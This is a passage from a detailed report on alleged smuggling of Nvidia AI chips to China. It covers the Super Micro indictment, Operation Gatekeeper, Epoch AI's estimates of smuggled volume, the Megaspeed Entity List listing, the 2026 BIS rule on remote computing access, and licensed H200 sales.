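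About 5% of what Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from this customer, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Others made the profit on resale. Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), suggests that smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that rate, the $510 million of servers shipped in those three weeks would have brought in another $255 million to $510 million, before freight and other costs. When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not state how much the three men earned.

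### Why the inspections failed

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew. It put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Company-1 did not have enough data-centre space for what it was buying, so Chang allegedly helped produce false leases. Prosecutors say he also arranged for a "friendly" auditor. For an audit in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of real ones that had already left for China.

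Before the Commerce Department came to inspect Company-1's purchases in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. According to the indictment, Sun then made false statements to a Commerce officer about where the servers were.

Company-1 or its helpers supplied all the boxes, stickers and leases. Electricity records would have been harder to fake. Epoch estimates that the order was for about 80,000 chips, which would draw more than 100 megawatts with their servers and cooling. A local power company would know whether any customer was using that much. An inspector could also have detected dummy servers by asking to see them run.

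The friendly auditor resembles the auditors in Gujarat whom factories chose and paid to measure their pollution. Super Micro's compliance team had more reason to be strict than those auditors, because it was checking a customer, not its own employer. But the customer's orders brought in a great deal of money, and an executive who wanted the sales outranked the people trying to stop them.

When prosecutors announced the case, they did not explain how the FBI first learned of the scheme. Suspicion came long before the charges. Epoch notes that BIS had also placed a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment. By the time of the indictment, the servers at issue had left the United States.

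### Where the defendants stand

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial is due to start in March 2027. The court postponed it in June after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Super Micro, some of which might help the defence (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026).

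Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He has an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed its terms, and the court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Chang remains a fugitive. Despite Sun's plea, prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw. If Sun testifies before he is sentenced, Liaw's lawyers can point out that he has a strong reason to please the prosecution.

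Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, calls the company a victim. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that in August an investigation led by two independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme. The company fired some employees for breaking its policies but published few details. There is reason for caution, because a board member who reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024 found no sign of diversion, although the scheme was already under way if prosecutors are right.

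Other investigations continue. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, has asked for documents about Company-1, and shareholders have sued Super Micro, accusing it of hiding how much it depended on illicit sales. Authorities in Taiwan detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in July. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained in November that Super Micro had given only limited help with the ministry's inquiry, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The company says it has been responsive. Singapore is investigating false declarations about server purchases, and a government can object to fraud on its territory without accepting America's right to decide where the chips go.

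### Operation Gatekeeper and the case against Greg Lui

The first convictions for diverting AI chips came from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation announced in Houston in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling. Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. He paid $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China. The $160 million in the title of KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) includes chips that never left the United States.

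A know-your-customer check should have exposed Hao Global. The company had been inactive for ten years before it started ordering some of the world's most advanced chips, and it worked from a vacant office suite with a fake address. It had almost no assets of its own but received more than $50 million from companies and individuals tied to China. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, but he then sent them through Singapore and Malaysia with false shipping papers.

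Federal agents caught some of the chips before they left the country. They stopped a shipment of 32 in Atlanta in February 2025. That May, an undercover agent watched workers at a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, with taking part in related schemes. Hsu had admitted his crime, but the charges against Gong and Yuan were unproven when prosecutors announced them.

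Gatekeeper involved much smaller quantities than the Super Micro case. The chips Hsu got to China were worth about a tenth as much as the servers that Liaw and the others allegedly diverted in three weeks.

In the autumn of 2026, shortly before Sun's plea, US authorities arrested another technology chief executive, Greg Lui, in California. They accuse him of smuggling $300 million of Nvidia servers to China. The government still has to prove this, as it does in Liaw's case. If the accusation is correct, Lui's operation was about six times as large as the successful part of Hsu's.

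### What Nvidia could have noticed

Critics of Nvidia argue that it should have noticed sales this large. Company-1 was buying billions of dollars of servers without the data centres to house them, and one of Nvidia's biggest partners got a twentieth of its revenue from Company-1. Epoch also quotes a news report about a broker, known as William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. The inspectors wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed, which does not require finding out who will own it afterwards.

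Nvidia has said it had no evidence of such schemes. In December 2025 it called reports of them "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. It said then that it had received no tips about sham data centres built to deceive it and that it pursued any tip it got. Prosecutors say Sun was preparing dummy servers for the Commerce Department's visit that same month. Nvidia has also argued that smuggled chips are a bad investment because it services and supports only authorised products.

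The second argument is hard to reconcile with the black-market price. Buyers who pay up to twice the normal price evidently think they can do without Nvidia's support or get help elsewhere. The first argument is more plausible. Nvidia sold its chips to a well-known American manufacturer, whose own auditors were allegedly shown a staged display when they visited the warehouse. Nvidia was one step further removed, so it could have been unaware of the smuggling.

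But Nvidia had little financial reason to look harder. It earns the same on a chip whether or not someone later smuggles it, unless the government punishes the company or cuts its lawful sales. Unlike the Danish banks, a chipmaker offered a large order gains from its customer's evasion, at least in the short run.

### How many chips reached China

Prosecutors can describe only the schemes they have found. Epoch tried to estimate the total number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, including undetected ones. It combined two estimates, one based on the schemes that diverted chips from lawful supply and the other based on the market that sold them in China.

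For the diversion count, Epoch listed a dozen cases from indictments and news investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, because many of the chips were B200s, a newer model that Epoch counts as about 2.5 H100s. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that second figure. Super Micro's servers account for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for another 111,000. When Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, it cited a guilty plea for only one entry, Hao Global, with 1,776 chips.

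Epoch then reduced the total to allow for allegations that might be false or exaggerated. It assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Super Micro servers had reached China, as had anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also assumed that the reporting as a whole was about 80% accurate. Using the middle of each range lowers the total from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 191,000, and multiplying by 80% lowers it to 153,000.

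The last step is to divide by the detected share of smuggling, for which Epoch's middle value is 25%. That gives about 610,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's own median for the diversion count is lower, at 530,000, because Epoch ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range and took the middle result. The middle 90% of results run from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch based its figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. It also reasoned that chip diversion is easier to detect afterward than to stop, because catching a repeat smuggler reveals earlier shipments.

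Epoch's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The medians are almost the same, so the discrepancy has little effect on the central estimate of total smuggling. It has more effect on the low end of that estimate. With 153,000 H100-equivalents confirmed, a rate of 80% would imply a total of about 190,000, while 60% would imply 255,000. At 10%, the lower limit in both versions, the total would be about 1.5 million.

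The resale count starts with sellers in China, where it is legal to sell chips that American rules forbid and many sellers advertise openly. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch estimated that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, then multiplied the two. Using the geometric mean of each range, about 75 sellers sold about 1,600 chips each, or roughly 120,000 in all.

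The figure of 120,000 leaves out chips that users smuggled in for themselves. Epoch assumed that about 82% of chips passed through the market, which raises the estimate to about 145,000. It also allowed for a few very large dealers, especially between April and July 2025, when a US restriction cut Chinese firms off from the H20, which they had been buying legally. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips reached China in those months. Over the two years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

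Epoch averaged random results from the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion count because it rests on cases with stated quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is close to the resale figure, even though the diversion count had more weight, because both methods occasionally produce very high results. An average that includes one of these is high even if the other result is ordinary, which raises the median.

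Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods have different errors. They probably share some, because five of the cases appear on both lists and some of the chips that the Financial Times saw for sale may have come from Super Micro's alleged diversion. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than Epoch's interval.

Earlier estimates are lower than Epoch's, but the ranges overlap. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended their work to 2025. Epoch compares the figures as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets.

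| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

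The gap is wider in H100-equivalents than in chips because Epoch assumed that smugglers carried more of the newer models. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch used CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their volumes. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, the error affects all three estimates.

Trade records could provide a more independent check. Goods going from Malaysia to China should appear in both Malaysia's export records and China's import records. A mismatch between the two emerged after Epoch's estimate and is a possible sign of diversion. A smuggler has a strong reason to misdescribe servers as they leave Malaysia but less reason to hide them from China, which does not enforce the American rule. But the records can also differ because goods pass through Hong Kong or the two customs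 services classify them differently. Customs categories also mix AI servers with ordinary computers, so a gap in dollars cannot be converted into H100-equivalents without guessing what was shipped.

If Epoch's median is right, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The controls made those chips more expensive, and they may have kept out many more that buyers would have imported at the normal price. But smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025, and the temporary restriction on the H20 increased the incentive to smuggle. Epoch thinks recent prosecutions may have reduced smuggling since then, but it has no figures for 2026.

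Epoch counts a chip as detected if a journalist has plausibly reported its diversion, even when no one has been charged. A smuggler's chance of punishment, Becker's p, must therefore be a good deal lower than the 25% detection rate.

### What companies and individuals pay

The penalties the government has collected come mostly from large companies, above all Applied Materials and Cadence. Applied Materials' machines went to a listed customer, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Cadence's sales to the military university totaled about $45 million from 2015 to 2021, and its penalties were roughly three times that amount.

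| Party | Goods at issue | Stage of the case | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126 million | Settled with BIS | $252 million |
| Cadence | About $45 million | Guilty plea and BIS settlement | $140 million |
| Hsu | $160.8 million bought or sought, about $50 million shipped | Guilty plea | Up to 10 years in prison |
| Sun | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1 | Guilty plea | Sentencing due September 2027 |
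| Liaw | The same | Not guilty plea, trial due March 2027 | Up to 30 years if convicted on all three original counts |
| Chang | The same | Fugitive | None so far |

Neither settlement threatened the company's survival. Applied Materials' fine was less than 1% of its revenue of about $28 billion in its 2025 financial year, and Cadence's penalties were about 3% of its 2024 revenue. Still, the fines far exceeded the profit on the forbidden sales, so a manager who expected to be caught would have turned those sales down. Cadence settled four years after its last unlawful sale, and that delay weakened the deterrent.

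In the smuggling cases, individuals face prison, while Super Micro, which received $2.5 billion from Company-1, has paid no penalty. US prosecutors can charge a company for a crime that an employee commits in the course of his job and partly for the company's benefit. They may still charge Super Micro, and the grand jury continues to collect documents from it. If BIS established that the company's violations covered the whole $2.5 billion, it could in theory demand a $5 billion penalty.

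Prosecuting Liaw alone could still deter other executives. They cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, and they are likely to hear about the trial of a prominent founder in their own industry. The threat is less of a deterrent to someone like Chang, as long as he can avoid arrest.

### Paying informants

Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme used thousands of dummy servers. People had to make them, take them to the warehouse and unpack them. A large reward might have led one of those people to report the scheme to BIS, even if he saw nothing wrong with selling chips to China. This makes rewards useful in places where few people see the American rule as legitimate.

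The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give informants between 10% and 30% of the fines their information helps to collect. The bill is modelled on the SEC's programme for reporting securities fraud and would protect informants from retaliation by their employers. For a penalty the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million, more than most employees could expect to earn from keeping quiet.

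The formula works less well in smuggling cases. A front company may have no money left when the fine arrives, which would make an informant's 30% share worthless, and a prison sentence produces no fine to share. The Super Micro case has not yet led to a payment, so somebody who reported the warehouse in 2025 would still be waiting. Congress could add a share of the value of seized goods to the reward. At 10%, an informant would have received about $3 million from the New Jersey seizure, as a reward for calling before the chips left the country.

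Rewards also attract useless tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than half of them from two people, and paid about $255 million to 47 informants. BIS agents already have 26 open cases each, so the bureau would need more staff just to sort the reports. The people who know most about a diversion often live in Southeast Asia or China, where the bill's protections would be hard to enforce. A Chinese employee who helped the U.S. government could receive a large reward but might have to leave China first.

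## Megaspeed, licensed sales and the 2026 rule on rented computing

Megaspeed International is the Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips make up about two-fifths of Epoch's diversion count. Unlike Hao Global, it had a real business. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records. Most lawyers and officials thought American law allowed a company to rent out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, but shipping the same chips to China without a licence was a crime. US investigators suspect that Megaspeed also did this, but prosecutors had not charged it by late November 2026.

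### From suspicion to the Entity List

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after officials monitoring for diversion noticed suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed and put it on an internal "no-sell" list. The Justice Department has since taken charge of the criminal inquiry, according to a joint statement by the two departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision.

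That gap mattered because a company's no-sell list binds only that company, while the Entity List binds every supplier of controlled US goods. BIS can also list a buyer without proving a crime. Here it cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is far easier to show than a conspiracy.

BIS listed six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the same day, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. According to Mint, nobody has established that Megaspeed diverted chips. It has not been charged, so there is no official figure for what it might have gained. At Epoch's mark-up of 1.5 to 2 times, each $1 billion of diverted hardware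 would yield a gain of $500 million to $1 billion before other costs.

The delay drew criticism from both parties and from inside the administration. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said the Commerce Department still had to explain why the listing "took so long", according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the department's investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months and that Commerce "had the pen", and he asked whether Nvidia had known its client. BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025.

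President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that Lutnick might have delayed Megaspeed's listing because it could have caused "a blowup with China", as The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* reports. If that is right, BIS's speed depended on diplomacy as well as evidence, and a smuggler's risk of punishment falls whenever Washington wants to avoid a dispute with Beijing. Ricketts has proposed a bill that would force a decision on the listing within 30 days.

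Officials and critics also disagree about what the listing does. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, noted that BIS left out a footnote it often adds for Chinese AI companies. The footnote extends a listing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS rejects his reading and says existing rules already cover every advanced AI chip wherever it is made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with BIS but says less powerful foreign-made chips may still escape the controls. For the most powerful chips, the practical change is that BIS will now presume refusal of license applications instead of judging each on its merits.

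The listing does not affect the chips Megaspeed already has. Singapore has also imposed a small penalty, giving a former Megaspeed executive a stern warning and barring her from returning after police concluded she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company.

### Why renting was generally lawful

Export law developed to control things that cross a border. When a Chinese company trains a model on servers in Malaysia, the chips stay there and the customer receives only the results. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes that advice as widely cited.

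In October 2023 BIS banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries when they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not say whether the ban covered a Malaysian company that bought chips for itself and rented them to a Chinese one. The AI Diffusion Rule might have narrowed the gap, but BIS never enforced it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there met demand that could no longer be met in China.

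Lawyers call this kind of use remote access. It lets a Chinese AI company use the newest chips without paying a smuggler's mark-up or losing the manufacturer's support. But the provider can cut the company off, which may be one reason the black market survived.

Some politicians treated China's remote access to AI chips as cheating before BIS prohibited it. In April 2026, two Republican chairmen listed it with smuggling among the ways China was trying to "cheat and steal" (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026).

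BIS now argues that some of this renting was illegal all along. It says in the introduction to the new rule that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered exports where a Chinese company was the buyer or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's briefing, BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

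Suppose an operator in Johor bought chips in 2024 and rented 60% of its capacity to a Chinese tenant, relying on BIS's earlier advice. Under the new reading, its supplier may have needed a licence, and the operator is expected to admit to something it had good reason to think was allowed. Tom Tyler's respondents in Chicago judged the authorities largely by whether the procedure had been fair, and they would probably have thought this one unfair. The new reading could also affect Megaspeed, since Alibaba rented much of its equipment.

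BIS may lack the power to regulate renting at all. It had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the new rule, so a company accused of violating it could argue in court that BIS exceeded its authority.

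### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency announcing its own regulation. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Under the new rule, anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre needs a licence if the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS will judge applications case by case.

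The limit is low. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre exceeds the limit of 12,000,000 if it provides 758 H100s to Chinese companies. The number is the same for the H200, which differs from the H100 mainly in memory and has the same TPP. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit. Five of Nvidia's large server racks, each with 72 B200s, are enough.

Epoch's power estimate for the Super Micro servers implies that 758 chips would draw about one megawatt. In guidance from May 2025, BIS had told exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. Electricity records might have exposed Company-1's dummy servers, but a tenant with 800 chips would barely change a large data centre's electricity bill.

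At the limit, 758 H100s running for a full year at 40% of their top speed would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A Chinese developer that stayed within the limit could therefore train a fairly large model, but it would take a year.

An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a tenant's servers among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning separate sites that share workloads over a network and work as one. BIS exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

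The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, since chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company might therefore rent computing power in Virginia that an operator in Malaysia would need a licence to provide. American officials can at least subpoena the operator in Virginia.

### Knowing the customer's customers

The rule depends on information that chip sellers have not usually collected, and until now the "knowledge" standard had made it safer for them not to ask. A seller must now obtain details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether companies from China or the other covered countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its tenants. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation until the seller resolves the doubt.

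The checks cover the tenant's clients as well as its owners. Holland & Knight explains that a licence may also be needed when a tenant from outside China trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A seller in California may therefore have to ask what a Singaporean start-up that rents a Malaysian operator's servers does for its clients.

Responsibility also continues after delivery. When an operator starts using chips it already has to provide Chinese companies with computing power above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its permission. This makes the operator liable, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

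The new presumption handles missing answers better than false ones. In Denmark, the tax authority could trust employers' reports because employers gained nothing by falsifying them. A data centre that admits to having a Chinese tenant may lose the tenant, and the seller may lose the order, so neither has much reason to question a form that reports no such tenant. Even honest colocation companies, which provide the building, power and cooling for other people's servers, may not know who uses the computing power.

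Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS took an average of 62 days per application in 2025, so an operator that takes more than four weeks to prepare its application may miss the deadline. The deadline applies to providers of "significant" computing power, a term the rule does not define, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million limit.

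Operators that miss it risk losing future supplies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year or two, but a much weaker one to an operator that has all the chips it wants and a Chinese tenant with a long lease.

### Five countries and one exemption

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for certain pre-approved firms. When it decides on licences for the five countries, BIS will consider how well each government controls exports and cooperates with BIS agents, according to The National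 Law Review (2026).

American-owned companies do not need these licences if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the products, quantities and parties involved, but they remain subject to the 12 million TPP limit. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* quotes Ramkishen Rajan, a professor at the National University of Singapore, as saying that two companies in the same building could face quite different rules because of where their headquarters are. Its example is the telecoms company Singtel, which rents out Nvidia chips mainly to Singapore's public sector and research agencies but will need licences that Google and Microsoft will not.

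BIS can defend this on practical grounds, because it can inspect an American company's head office and fine the company in the United States. But a Singaporean firm with no Chinese customers may see a rule that protects its competitors, and such resentment reduces an enforcer's goodwill among the firms whose records it needs.

### The 880,000 licensed chips

On the day the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of US licenses for AI chip sales to China. Companies had asked to export 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X.

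After restricting the H20 in April 2025, the administration allowed sales of that chip and AMD's MI308 to resume in return for 15% of the revenue. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) attaches the 15% share to the H200, which seems to be a mistake. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. A rule in January 2026 added conditions, including third-party review and limits tied to Nvidia's American sales. It also excluded military users and restricted remote access by some others, according to remarks in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

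Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) and The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) report the approvals for individual buyers. The remainder below is the total of 879,868 minus these approvals.

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Chips approved | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17% |
| ByteDance | About 150,000 | 17% |
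| Didi | 99,780 | 11% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | Under 1% |
| Remainder | About 358,000 | 41% |

Each of these chips has at least as much TPP as an H100. The approvals therefore exceed Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and are about 1,160 times the 12 million TPP that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The comparison with the rental limit is a little unfair, because BIS only starts to examine deals at that limit and the 880,000 chips had already been examined.

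Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than were approved. As of 11 May, the records marked the orders as approved but not shipped. Nvidia says it made limited shipments and has since stopped. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), Nvidia also reported $2.4 billion of quarterly revenue from the H200 and related chips in China. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved.

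How well BIS examined the licence applications is in dispute. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which received 31% of the approvals, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had cleared their licences. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Nvidia also named two firms in its applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, that committee chairman Brian Mast calls suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found their offices empty. Mast has not proved the accusation, and he did not claim to know that BIS had approved sales to the two firms.

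Nvidia replies that the review took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. That share shows some restraint about quantity, but it does not measure how carefully anyone checked the buyers.

### Do legal sales weaken the black market?

Becker's model supports legal sales because they can make smuggling unprofitable without any new enforcement agents. The trader in the earlier example buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China for $150 million. If Nvidia could lawfully sell the same servers there and passed on the government's 25% share in full, it would charge about $133 million, since three-quarters of that is $100 million. No buyer would then pay a smuggler more, so the trader's gain would fall from $50 million to $33 million. A 25% chance of a $200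 million fine would still cost him $50 million on average, so a deal that used to break even would lose about $17 million.

The argument holds only if anyone who wants the chip can buy it. BIS approved a quarter of what companies requested, which leaves about 2.5 million chips of unmet demand, some of it from buyers who would pay extra. H200 licences also don't help buyers who want the B200, which Nvidia may not sell to China and which made up much of the smuggling Epoch counted. The administration defends the licences on the grounds that the chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), but that gap also makes them compete less with what smugglers bring in.

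Smugglers did a large trade in the months when Washington blocked the H20, which gives the argument some support. But the newer B200 was becoming available at the same time, and buyers may have wanted it anyway. Megaspeed is a possible counterexample. It had a large lawful business renting chips to a Chinese customer and, if investigators are right, was still tempted to divert some.

Opponents reply that the controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and a licensed chip adds as much to it as a smuggled one. Licences can also make violations harder to detect. Before December 2025, an H200 in China was evidence that somebody had broken the law. Now an investigator has to find out whether the chip came with a licence and whether the approved buyer still has it.

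They also say that the policy makes enforcement look arbitrary. The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving smuggled H200s, in the same month that Trump said Nvidia could sell them to China. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, stressed this in January. Alan Hsu could get ten years in prison for unlicensed exports of chips that Nvidia might soon be licensed to sell to China.

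Governments can reasonably punish people for selling without a licence what others may sell with one, as they do with medicines. The public accepts the rule for medicines because a pharmacist's licence is related to safety. When the condition for a licence is a quarter of the revenue, a trader can more easily tell himself that he is avoiding a tax, so he feels less discomfort about breaking the rule (M in the earlier formula). Former officials have also objected to trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, and Congress may examine whether the government has the authority to take a share.

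Many in Congress want more control over the licences. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January for Mast's bill, which would require licences for such chips. The bill would also require that Congress be notified before a sale and let it block the export, as it can with major arms sales. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post that criticised the bill for limiting the president's authority.

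### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his country was not there to enforce other countries' export controls. He also said that companies should not use Singapore to get around them and that he would help American officials carry out checks, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). A week later Jacob Helberg, a senior US State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation.

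Singapore combines these positions by prosecuting false statements made in Singapore. Its police began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers, an offence under local law wherever the servers went. Singapore and the United States investigated the firm for months without sharing information. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, says in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that the police realised BIS was also interested in the company only around June, when it wanted to check shipments there.

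Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and FBI gave little help when asked to assist its investigations, especially where Super Micro was concerned. Teo was more forgiving, and noted that police forces often have reasons to withhold information. Still, the United States wants Singapore's evidence and will find it harder to get if it shares none of its own.

Malaysia has more money at stake, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Even before BIS announced the rule, bankers said about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stopped, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the restrictions would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027.

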